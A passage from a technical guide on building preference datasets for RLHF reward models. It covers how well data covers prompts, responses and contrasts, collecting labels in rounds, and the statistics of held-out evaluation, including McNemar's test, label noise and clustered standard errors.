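Even with careful annotators and pairs of suitable difficulty, a dataset can leave out something the reward model will have to judge. A dataset covers the prompts if it includes the kinds of request the policy will receive, such as coding questions as well as requests for summaries. It covers the responses if it includes the kinds of answer the policy will write, and it covers the contrasts if its pairs of responses differ in the ways the reward model will have to weigh.

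The need for contrasting responses to the same prompt is easy to overlook. A dataset with only long summaries of long posts and short summaries of short posts would cover a range of lengths, but no pair would show whether people prefer the longer of two summaries of the same post.

### Why more of the same comparisons may not help

A label depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so anything the responses have in common cancels out. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that labels can therefore be used to estimate a feature's weight only if the feature affects the difference between responses.

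Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show how this limits accuracy. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of d features and that training sets only the weights. Leaving out minor terms, their result implies that for a new pair of responses

error in the predicted score gap ≤ C × √(d / n) × √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z)

Here n is the number of labelled comparisons, C is a constant, z is the difference in features between the two new responses, and Σ summarises the feature differences within the labelled pairs. If the features vary independently, the last factor is the square root of a sum of ratios, one for each feature. Each ratio is the feature's squared difference in the new pair divided by its average squared difference in the labelled pairs.

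If the new responses differ only in length, and 1% of the labelled pairs differ in length by the same amount, the last factor is √100 = 10. The team would then need 100 times as many comparisons to get the same bound as it would if every pair differed in length. If no labelled pair differs in length, the calculation divides by zero and no number of comparisons is enough.

The bound shows what the error depends on, but it is too loose to use for deciding how much data to collect. For example, if scores can range from -4 to 4, C includes a factor of about 57.

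A two-feature example gives more realistic numbers. Suppose a summary's reward rises by 0.8 for each factual error it avoids and falls by 0.5 for every 20 extra words. The table shows how precisely different sets of labels determine these two weights.

| Labelled comparisons | Standard error of the accuracy weight | Standard error of the length weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs that differ by one error and have equal length | 0.07 | no estimate |
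| 100,000 pairs of the same kind | 0.007 | no estimate |
| The first 1,000 pairs, plus 100 that differ only by 20 words | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 pairs in which the more accurate summary is always 20 words longer | no separate estimate | no separate estimate |

The extra 99,000 comparisons in the second row provide no information about length, but the 100 new ones in the third row are enough for a usable estimate.

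In the last row, both features vary but always together. The more accurate summary scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 higher, so 57% of annotators prefer it. A reward model with the correct weights would predict this split, but so would one that ignored accuracy and added 0.3 for every 20 words. Suppose a new pair contains an accurate summary that is 20 words shorter than the inaccurate one. The correct weights score the accurate summary 1.3 higher, which implies that 79% of people prefer it. The other reward model predicts 43% because it scores the inaccurate summary higher.

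A real reward model has thousands of features, and training usually adjusts them. The model also starts with what it learned as a language model, so it may judge an unlabelled contrast correctly, but the labels provide no evidence of whether it does.

Gaps in coverage do more damage once a policy starts choosing responses by their scores. Suppose annotators have compared response A with B 10,000 times, but C with B only once. B is the best of the three, and 69% of people would prefer it to C. There is a 31% chance that the only label comparing C with B favours C, however many more times annotators compare A with B. If it does, training pushes C's score well above B's, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring response will choose C.

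Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which a policy that maximizes the estimated reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best reward on average, however many comparisons the reward model learns from. When they subtract an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated rewards, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They argue that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar effect because it keeps the policy near responses the data cover. Both methods also discourage good responses that nobody has labelled. To fill gaps in the data, they suggest labelling the pairs of responses whose differences the existing data cover worst.

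### Why the policy moves away from the labelled responses

Optimisation makes high-scoring responses more probable, including many that the starting model would almost never write. Stiennon and colleagues measured this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between a summary's probability under the new policy and under the starting model. The divergence was 18 for their final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, so a typical summary was about 66 million (e¹⁸) times as probable as before. For a summary of 40 tokens (words or parts of words), that is an average factor of only about 1.6 per token.

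The policy also drifts toward responses that the reward model overrates, and large errors are more likely where labels are scarce. Teams therefore collect labels in rounds. Each time they retrain the reward model, they keep the old comparisons and add new ones of the latest policy's responses.

The OpenAI summarisation project built four versions of its reward model. The next table, calculated from the published label counts, shows where the new summaries for each version came from. "Imitation" means both summaries in a comparison came from people or from models trained to imitate them. "Best-of-N" means at least one was the highest-scoring of between 8 and 512 samples, and neither came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. "Trained policy" means at least one came from such a policy.

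| Reward model | New labels | Imitation | Best-of-N | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 31,124 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Third | 5,231 | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| Fourth | 17,564 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| All | 64,709 | 63% | 14% | 23% |

Best-of-N sampling is an easy way to see where optimisation might lead, because it needs no policy training. However, it doesn't move far from the original policy, since even the best of 512 samples has a KL divergence from it of only 5.2.

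The third reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences under heavy optimisation. Only 5.5% of its labels involved a trained policy, and that policy's KL divergence was 1.8, while the researchers' test included a policy with a divergence of 250. For the fourth reward model, they added summaries from policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19, a range that includes the final policies' divergences of 14 and 18.

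A similar distance does not guarantee good coverage, because two policies can drift equally far in different directions. The final policies were trained against the fourth reward model, so its training data could not include their summaries. Stiennon and colleagues did not train a reward model on the same number of labels using only summaries from imitation models, so their results cannot show how much the fresh comparisons helped. They say they chose the sources as they went along.

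New comparisons can be harder to label. In the last round, 72% of the comparisons involving a trained policy were between two summaries from the same policy, and agreement between researchers on pairs of this kind fell as low as about 65%. Pairing some of the latest responses with older ones gives annotators clearer differences. Keeping the older labels also helps the reward model penalise faults that the latest policy no longer shows but a future one could show again.

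### On-policy collection in 2026

Lambert says preference projects use "on-policy" loosely, to mean that responses come from the current family of models rather than its latest version. He describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and says a smaller contract costs about $500,000. Teams expect to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems, and hope the data will visibly improve the model by week four or five. Meta collected its Llama 2 preference data in 14 stages.

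The schedule is risky for an inexperienced team. Vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, so the team may not be able to postpone the remaining batches. If the team cannot quickly train on each batch and measure the result, it may have to keep buying comparisons of responses from a model it doesn't trust.

Lambert acknowledges that the need for on-policy data is poorly documented. His evidence includes reports on Llama 2 and early versions of Claude, in which several rounds of training improved the final model. He also cites research published with RewardBench 2 in 2025, which found that on-policy data is particularly important for effective RLHF, compared with popular datasets that pool responses from many models. As of 2026, he knows of no open model released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The theoretical case for collecting data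 in rounds is strong, but outsiders cannot check how much laboratories gain from it.

Developers also need to collect prompts deliberately. According to Lambert, writing prompts is now one of the main uses of human labour in this stage of training, because the prompts determine which topics the model trains on. The data often covers conversations poorly. Annotators usually compare responses only to the final message, so a reward model may train on few comparisons from earlier in a conversation.

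### When a reward model transfers to new prompts

A reward model can sometimes predict human preferences on a subject for which it had no preference labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs only on summaries of Reddit posts, yet on news summaries the 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with annotators 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% rate at which annotators agreed with each other. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with annotators 62.4% of the time.

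The subject changed from Reddit posts to news, but the task was still summarisation, and many of the same differences between summaries matter in both settings. For example, an invented fact is a fault in either kind of summary. However, the annotation instructions for news gave less weight to flowing sentences and to matching the purpose of the original text. A reward model trained on Reddit labels could not have learned that change from its data.

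The result provides little evidence about whether a reward model transfers to a different task. A reward model that has learned to spot missing points in summaries has not been trained on labels for whether a program runs or a request is dangerous.

### Composition against size

Experiments by Shen and colleagues show how much the match between training data and test can matter. On RewardBench, reward models trained on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, scored higher than those trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The advantage appears to be in the safety part of the benchmark, where SafeRLHF led at every sample size. UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, led on chat, and HH-RLHF led on reasoning.

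The safety and chat results held for reward models of different sizes. The evidence on reasoning is weaker, because the researchers say most of their reward models were not good enough at reasoning or difficult chat for a proper comparison of datasets. For most datasets and tasks, adding comparisons from the same dataset did not improve the benchmark score, and sometimes lowered it.

SafeRLHF loses its advantage on a different test. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. They also measured connectivity, which is low when two reward models could give nearly the same score gaps on the training pairs but very different scores on the test responses. In the simplest case, connectivity depends on the feature direction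 that varies least in the data, much as in Zhu and colleagues' theory.

| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With equal amounts of data, reward models trained on the best and worst datasets differ in accuracy by eight points. SHP has smaller score gaps than the two safety-focused datasets but much higher connectivity, and its reward model is about four points more accurate than theirs. UltraFeedback does best, as expected when training and test prompts come from the same source.

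Connectivity does not perfectly predict how the datasets rank by accuracy. SafeRLHF has far less connectivity than HH-RLHF but about the same accuracy, given standard errors of 0.5 and 0.3 points. In Pukdee and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and a reward model supplied the test labels. Still, a team that finds low connectivity between its data and its intended prompts has good reason to look for missing contrasts before it buys more similar data.

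### More prompts, or more responses per prompt?

A team can ask for one comparison on each of many prompts, or have annotators rank several responses to fewer prompts. Ranking four responses produces six pairs, but the pairs are not independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, A must be above C. If the annotator misreads B, the mistake can affect every pair that includes B. All six pairs also share whatever is unusual about the prompt.

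Suppose responses A, B and C have scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 0. If we treat the three pairs as independent, the Bradley–Terry model gives a 19% chance of a circular result, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which a ranking cannot produce. The Plackett–Luce model avoids this problem by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response and then the best of those left.

Ouyang and colleagues split rankings into pairs for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method still converges on the right weights if the Plackett–Luce model is correct, but that fitting the whole ranking makes better use of a large dataset.

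A standard formula from survey statistics roughly estimates how much information pairs lose by sharing a prompt. If m pairs come from one prompt and the evidence from any two of them has correlation ρ, they carry as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent pairs. The table applies this formula to 10,000 pairs, with two illustrative values of ρ.

| Responses per prompt | Pairs per prompt | Prompts needed | Independent pairs if ρ = 0.2 | Independent pairs if ρ = 0.5 |
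|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 6 | 1,667 | 5,000 | 2,857 |
| 9 | 36 | 278 | 1,250 | 541 |

Rankings can still be an efficient use of annotators' time, because the annotator reads the prompt only once. Suppose a post has 300 words and each summary has 40. Ranking four summaries means reading 460 words, about as much as 1.2 comparisons on new posts would require. The ranking is worth 3 independent comparisons if ρ is 0.2 and 1.7 if ρ is 0.5, so it is more efficient in both cases. With a 20-word question and 300-word answers, the same reading would cover two new comparisons, so ranking is more efficient only if ρ is low. These figures leave out the extra thought that ranking takes. Zhu and colleagues cite advice against asking people to compare more than seven options at once.

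More responses to the same prompt can give the reward model more comparisons, but they don't broaden the range of prompts in the data. A team should therefore first collect enough prompts of every kind it expects, then consider ranking more responses per prompt where prompts are slow to read or expensive to write.

### A practical coverage check

The check starts with a table whose rows are prompt types and whose columns are response sources. In each cell, the team records the number of training comparisons and the reward model's accuracy on a separate sample of, say, 100 comparisons. The invented example below has 10,000 training comparisons, and both responses in each pair come from the source shown.

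| Prompt type | Starting model | Current policy | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3,000 (71%) | 900 (69%) | 1,100 (73%) |
| Factual questions | 2,000 (70%) | 400 (66%) | 600 (72%) |
| Code | 700 (68%) | 0 (54%) | 300 (66%) |
| Harmful requests | 800 (74%) | 50 (72%) | 150 (75%) |

If the test comparisons had the same mix as the training data, overall accuracy would be about 71%. But during the next round of optimisation, the reward model will score only the current policy's responses. If the four prompt types are equally common, its average accuracy on those responses is 65%.

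A reasonable minimum is 200 training comparisons per cell. If all 200 pairs contain a contrast worth 0.8, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.15. Three cells fall short of this minimum. The reward model is fairly accurate on the current policy's answers to harmful requests despite having only 50 comparisons there, probably because it has learned from the other two columns. On the current policy's code, it does little better than chance, so the team should buy those labels first.

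When a cell has plenty of data but low accuracy, the team should measure how often annotators agree on it before buying more, because disagreement may limit the accuracy the model can reach. The team should also retest the worst cell on new comparisons. With 100 comparisons per cell, the margin of error is about ±9 points. If true accuracy were 70% in all 12 cells, the lowest measured accuracy would still average about 62% or 63% by chance.

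To check whether the contrasts vary separately, which cell counts do not show, the team can count how often the more accurate response is also the longer one, among pairs that differ in accuracy. If it is longer in 480 of 500 such pairs, the team can barely tell from the labels whether annotators prefer accuracy or length. The team should then add pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter, for instance by cutting unnecessary words from accurate answers, and have annotators label them.

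## How large must the held-out set be to tell 62% from 70%?

Suppose a team tests two reward models on 100 held-out comparisons. Its current model ranks 62 correctly and a new one ranks 70 correctly. Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how often reward models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 61% across five subjects, and Athene-RM-70B averaged 69%.

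A different 100 comparisons would have given different counts. Each comparison adds 1 if the model ranks it correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and when true accuracy is p, the variance of that contribution is p(1 − p). Measured accuracy on n independent comparisons therefore has

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 held-out comparisons, an accuracy of 62% has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) = 4.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 9.5 points, so the interval runs from 52.5% to 71.5%. For an accuracy of 70%, it runs from 61% to 79%.

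| Held-out comparisons | Margin at 62% | Margin at 70% | Margin on the gap, if each model has its own set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.5 points | ±9.0 | ±13.1 |
| 200 | ±6.7 | ±6.4 | ±9.3 |
| 500 | ±4.3 | ±4.0 | ±5.9 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | ±2.8 | ±4.1 |
| 2,000 | ±2.1 | ±2.0 | ±2.9 |

Halving a margin takes four times as many comparisons. The margins in the last column are wider than the others because both measured accuracies vary, and their variances add. If the true accuracies were 62% and 70% and each model had its own 100 comparisons, the worse model would score higher about one time in nine.

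### How many comparisons detect the gap

To plan a held-out set, a team has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. The usual choice is a 5% chance of declaring a difference when the models are equally accurate, and an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting a real difference of the expected size.

To count as significant at the 5% level, a measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured gap would fall short half the time. Raising the power to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, so the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors wide. With a separate test set for each model, this gives

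n = 2.80² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.08² ≈ 550 comparisons in each set

With only 100 in each set, the power would be 22%.

The team can do much better by testing both models on the same comparisons. An unusually easy set raises both accuracies, so much of its effect on the gap cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. The result depends on D, the share of comparisons that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For a true gap of δ, the number of shared comparisons needed is

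n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − δ²))² / δ²

To detect a gap of 8 points, the team needs about 240 comparisons if D is 20% and about 365 if it is 30%. If the models' errors were independent, D would be 0.62 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.38 = 45%, and the team would again need about 550. Two reward models that share a base model and most of their training data should make many of the same errors, so their D should be lower.

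### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard significance test for comparing two models on the same held-out set. Here are possible results for two models with accuracies of 62% and 70% on 250 comparisons.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model right | 140 | 15 | 155 |
| Current model wrong | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| Total | 175 | 75 | 250 |

On 200 of the comparisons, the models are both right or both wrong, which is no help in choosing between them. The other 50 decide the matter. If the models were equally accurate, these 50 would split about evenly, like coin tosses. The new model won 35 of them and the current model 15. McNemar's statistic is

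(35 − 15)² / (35 + 15) = 8.0

If the two models were equally accurate, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 8.0 about 0.5% of the time, so the team can be fairly confident that the new model is better.

On 100 comparisons, the same percentages would give a split of 14 to 6 and a statistic of 3.2, which is not significant. With so few disagreements, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 occurs 11.5% of the time by chance.

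Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is a common way to compare them, but it can miss a significant difference. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, but it can also be significant when they do. In the 250-comparison example, the intervals of 56% to 68% and 64% to 76% overlap, and the difference is clearly significant. The check fails there partly because it ignores the pairing. It is too strict even for separate test sets, because it adds the two margins together, while the margin on the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares. With 400 comparisons in each set, the margins are 4.8 and 4.5 points. They add up to 9.3, so intervals centered 8 points apart overlap, but the margin on the gap is 6.5, so the difference is significant.

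### Labelling only the disagreements

A team can measure D before buying any held-out labels. One reward model is right and the other wrong on a pair exactly when they rank its two responses in opposite orders, so the team can score a few thousand unlabelled pairs with both models and count how often the orders differ.

Testing both models on the same pairs can also eliminate most of the labeling. Pairs that both models rank the same way don't affect McNemar's statistic, so annotators need to judge only the pairs on which the models disagree. If D, the share of such pairs, is 20%, labeling about 48 of 240 random pairs gives the same power as labeling all of them.

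However, a set labelled this way can be used only to compare these two models. It can't be used to measure how accurate either of them is, and a third model would disagree with them on other pairs. The pairs they disagree on are also likely to include more responses of similar quality than a random sample would, so annotators may be less reliable on them. A team that expects to test many models needs a full-size general held-out set.

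### Small gains

The number of comparisons rises with the inverse square of the gap. The next table assumes that the better model's accuracy is 70%.

| True gap | Each of two separate sets | Shared set, D = 10% | Shared set, D = 20% | Shared set, D = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 550 | 120 | 240 | 365 |
| 5 points | 1,400 | 310 | 630 | 940 |
| 3 points | 3,800 | 870 | 1,700 | 2,600 |
| 2 points | 8,400 | 2,000 | 3,900 | 5,900 |
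| 1.1 points | 27,500 | 6,500 | 13,000 | 19,500 |

The bottom row shows the gain that Stiennon and colleagues report from doubling their training data. Detecting it takes about 6,500 shared comparisons, even if the old and new reward models rank only 10% of pairs differently. A project with 10,000 labels could not spare that many. It could label only the pairs that the models rank differently, about 650, but it would still need 6,500 suitable pairs of responses to find them.

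Miller suggests that new test sets for language models should contain at least 1,000 questions. The figure comes from an example in which two models' scores differ by 3 points and the question-by-question differences have a variance of 1/9. For reward models, this corresponds to a D (the share of comparisons that exactly one of the two models gets right) of about 11%. If D is 20%, detecting the same gap takes 1,700 comparisons.

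Public benchmarks can miss small improvements too. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts with one pair each, so at a D of 20% it can reliably detect gaps of about 2.3 points. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, includes 16,038 pairs judged by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. It can detect gaps of about 1 point, or slightly more after excluding ties.

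A fixed percentage is a poor rule for setting aside held-out data, because a small project has to hold out a larger share of its data to detect the same gap. Stiennon and colleagues held out about 5% of their Reddit posts. A team that held out 5% of its comparisons would have 500 from a set of 10,000 and 3,250 from a set of 65,000. At a D of 20%, 500 comparisons are enough to detect a gap of about 5.6 points, and 3,250 are enough to detect a gap of about 2.2.

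Some evidence suggests that a carefully chosen set can be much smaller. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used 100 selected questions to estimate language models' accuracy on all of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, with an average error below 2 points. It selected questions whose results predict those on many others. The paper warns that these predictions can fail, for instance for a model specialised in one subject. They could also fail for a new reward model trained on unusual data. An average error of almost 2 points would still hide a gain of 1.1 points.

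### Label error shrinks the visible gap

Annotators sometimes choose the response that most people would reject. Let a be the chance that a label is right, meaning that it matches the majority's preference. Suppose the better model is right and the worse one wrong on a share b of comparisons, and the reverse is true on a share c. The true gap is b − c. But when a label is wrong, it credits the model that made the mistake, so

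visible gap = [ab + (1 − a)c] − [ac + (1 − a)b] = (2a − 1)(b − c)

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives the same factor for any two binary classifiers. The labels don't affect how often the two models disagree, so D stays the same. The smaller gap therefore has to be detected against almost the same amount of noise, which raises the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about 1/(2a − 1)², the same multiplier as for training labels. The table applies this multiplier to a true gap of 8 points with a D of 20%.

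| Chance that a label is right (a) | Agreement between annotators | Visible gap | Shared comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 8.0 points | 240 |
| 90% | 82% | 6.4 | 380 |
| 83% | 72% | 5.3 | 560 |
| 72% | 60% | 3.5 | 1,260 |
| 66% | 55% | 2.6 | 2,390 |

If a team measured 62% and 70% against ordinary human labels, the 8-point gap already includes the effect of label errors and needs no further correction. If those labels are right 83% of the time, the models would match the majority's preference on about 68% and 80% of comparisons, a true gap of 12 points. The correction matters when the expected gap comes from cleaner labels. A reward model that gains 8 points on an expert-checked benchmark might gain only about 5 on a team's own data with one label per comparison.

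A generalised form of McNemar's test can rank two classifiers even when the reference labels contain errors, provided those labels are better than random (*Binary Classifier Evaluation Without Ground Truth*).

### One label on more comparisons, or several on fewer

Suppose a team can afford 1,500 held-out labels, each with an 83% chance of being right. It could label 1,500 comparisons once, or label 500 comparisons three times and use the majority verdicts, which are right 92% of the time. For a true gap of 5 points and a D of 20%, the two plans compare as follows.

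| | Visible gap | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 comparisons, one label each | 3.3 points | 1.2 | 82% |
| 500 comparisons, three labels each | 4.2 points | 2.0 | 56% |

Taking the majority of three labels per comparison multiplies the visible gap by 1 + 2a(1 − a), which is 1.28 here and never exceeds 1.5. Labelling three times as many comparisons once each divides the standard error by √3, or 1.73, so it is always the better use of labels. Dorner and Hardt prove the same result for any odd number of labels per comparison, provided the budget is large enough. For small budgets, they calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, gap and label quality, and found no exceptions.

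*Don't Label Twice* makes three exceptions. Two of them apply when a team cares more about measuring one model's accuracy precisely than about ranking two models, and when unlabelled comparisons are expensive. In the second case, the break-even point is the same as for training labels.

The third exception is the most dangerous for reward models because it can reverse the ranking. It occurs when annotators make more mistakes on comparisons that the better model gets right. Suppose the worse model and many annotators are biased toward long answers. Only the better model is right on 14% of comparisons, where 60% of labels are correct. Only the worse model is right on another 6%, where 95% of labels are correct. The measured gap is then 0.20 × 14 − 0.90 × 6 = −2.6 points, so a very large test set with one label per comparison would reliably rank the worse model higher. Using the majority of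 25 labels per comparison would raise the gap to about +3.7 points.

Expert labels on part of the set can help. *Efficient model performance evaluation using a combination of expert and crowd-sourced labels* presents a statistical model that combines them with crowd labels. Its estimates are less biased than those from crowd labels alone and vary less than those from the few expert labels alone.

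Some researchers also favour more labels per item because a single label cannot show whether a comparison was a close call or nearly unanimous. The news site The Decoder describes the many-rater approach as giving a far richer picture of quality, in its report on a study that simulated thousands of ways to split a rating budget between items and raters. Dorner and Hardt partly agree. They advise collecting several labels on a small sample first, to understand the disagreement and improve the instructions, and then single labels for the large test set.

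### Several comparisons per prompt

The calculations so far assume independent comparisons. If a held-out set contains several pairs from each prompt, a reward model may get all the pairs from one prompt wrong for the same reason. As with training data, correlated pairs carry less information than independent ones. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective sample size is the number of comparisons divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. When a team compares two models, the relevant ρ is the correlation between the *differences* in the models' results, which may be lower than the correlation in either model's results.

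Detecting the 8-point gap requires 240 shared comparisons if they are independent. With four pairs per prompt and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, so the team needs about 385 comparisons from 96 prompts. If annotators ranked nine responses to each prompt, producing 36 pairs, the design effect would be 8, and the team would need about 1,900 comparisons, though from only 53 prompts.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked such predictions against real test results for language models. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. When the 100 test problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so the formula predicts a 2.8-fold increase,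 but Qiu measured a 3.5-fold increase. The prediction was too low because the 100-template tests used a large share of the available templates, which made their scores unusually stable. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.5.

Clustering mattered much less for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. The typical correlation within a repository was about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Qiu did not test reward models, so a team should estimate ρ from its own pilot.

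To calculate a margin from clustered results, a team can use Miller's clustered standard error. For each comparison, let d be 1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the current model is, and 0 otherwise. Subtract the average of d from each value, then add up the results within each prompt. The standard error is

(1/n) × √(sum over prompts of the squared prompt totals)

If the new model is right and the other is wrong on five pairs from one prompt, that prompt adds about 5² = 25 to the sum, while five such pairs from five different prompts would add about 5 in total. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error for a single model's score was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

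The clustered formula needs many prompts to work well. Qiu tested a related method that repeatedly resamples whole templates or repositories to see how much the score varies. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two repositories. Widening the ordinary interval by the square root of a design effect estimated from other data worked better, and those intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the clustered maths tests.

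Many published margins are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of ±3 points should be between ±5 and ±7.5. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, supports paired and clustered comparisons, using methods that are all decades old, according to its description.

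The simplest way to avoid correlation between pairs from the same prompt is to include only one pair per prompt in the held-out set. PPE's maths, science, coding and other correctness tests have about 2,555 prompts with five pairs each, or nearly 12,800 pairs in all. If that correlation (ρ) is 0.2, these are equivalent to about 7,100 independent pairs. That is enough to reliably detect an accuracy gap of about 1.5 points between two models that disagree on 20% of pairs (D). Six of the reward models in PPE have average accuracies between 60% and 63%, so the order of neighbouring models in that group may well be due to chance.

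### Results by category

An overall accuracy can hide a weakness in one kind of prompt, so teams often want separate results for code, safety and so on. Each category then needs enough comparisons of its own. Dividing 200 comparisons equally into four categories leaves 50 in each, which gives a margin of error of about ±13 points at 70% accuracy. At a D of 20%, PPE's 2,564 human-judged maths pairs are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 2.5 points, but its 338 Korean pairs are enough only for gaps of about 7 points or more.

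Testing many categories also produces more false alarms. If two equally accurate models face ten independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a significant difference. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of categories and test each at the 0.5% level. Detecting the 8-point gap would then take about 410 shared comparisons per category instead of 240, or 4,100 altogether. A team that cannot collect that many can choose one or two categories in advance to act on, and treat results in the rest as suggestions for further testing.

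The standard margin formula becomes unreliable in very small categories. If a model ranks 19 of 20 comparisons correctly, the formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%. If it ranks all 20 correctly, the margin is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many test sets with known true accuracies and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

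[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 19 out of 20, this gives 76% to 99%.

The choice of formula matters less for typical reward-model accuracies. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%, so many were near the extremes, where the standard formula is worst. For 62 correct out of 100, the Wilson interval is 52% to 71%, almost the same as the standard one. For comparing two models on the same small set, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, because the non-Bayesian intervals they tested contained the true gap too rarely. They prefer a Bayesian method that accounts for both models being scored on the same examples, which can give narrower intervals than one that ignores this.

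### Variation between training runs

All these tests compare two particular reward models, but a team deciding whether to buy more labels wants to know whether the data caused the difference in accuracy. Training twice on the same data with different random seeds, which set the new layer's starting weights and the order of the examples, would also produce models with different accuracies. A very large held-out set could show that one of these models was better, even though the difference came from the seed.

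Suppose true accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and the team trains k models on each dataset. Seed variation alone gives the difference between the two datasets' average accuracies a standard error of s × √(2/k). If s is 1 point and the team trains one model on each dataset, the margin from seeds is ±2.8 points, however many held-out comparisons it uses. That hardly matters for a gap of 8 points. To detect a gain of 1.1 points with 80% power, the team would need about 13 models per dataset, even with an unlimited held-out set. If s were 0.5 points, it would need about four.

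The sources above don't give a typical value of s for reward models, so a team should measure it by training its current model three to five times on the same data. The repeat runs take computing time but need no new labels. When the team compares two datasets, it should average the results for each held-out comparison over the runs before calculating the standard error, because five runs on 500 comparisons don't produce 2,500 independent observations.

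Reward models that write out a judgement before choosing a response may give different verdicts on the same pair, which adds another source of variation. Averaging several verdicts per pair reduces this variation. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. An ordinary reward model gives the same score every time, so repeated scoring would not help.

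## What should the held-out set contain, and what does its accuracy predict?

Accuracy on a held-out set can mislead even when the set contains thousands of comparisons. The margin of error accounts only for chance in which comparisons the team sampled, not for overlap with the training data, responses unlike those the reward model will have to score, or the effect of testing many models and reporting the best.

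### Split by prompt, not by pair

Suppose annotators rank four responses to each prompt, which gives six pairs, and the team sets aside a random 10% of all pairs. For 98% of the held-out pairs, both responses will also appear in training pairs. The correct ranking can often be deduced from those training pairs. For example, if they rank A above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. About 43% of the held-out rankings can be deduced this way.

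A reward model that has memorised its training pairs can correctly rank held-out pairs that overlap with them without learning anything that applies to new prompts. If 43% of the held-out pairs overlap, and the model correctly ranks 90% of those and 70% of the rest, its measured accuracy is 0.43 × 90% + 0.57 × 70% ≈ 79%, although it would reach only 70% on new prompts.

The team should therefore put each prompt and all its responses on the same side of the split. Stiennon and colleagues held out whole Reddit posts and removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates from about 3 million posts, since two copies of a post could otherwise have landed on opposite sides.

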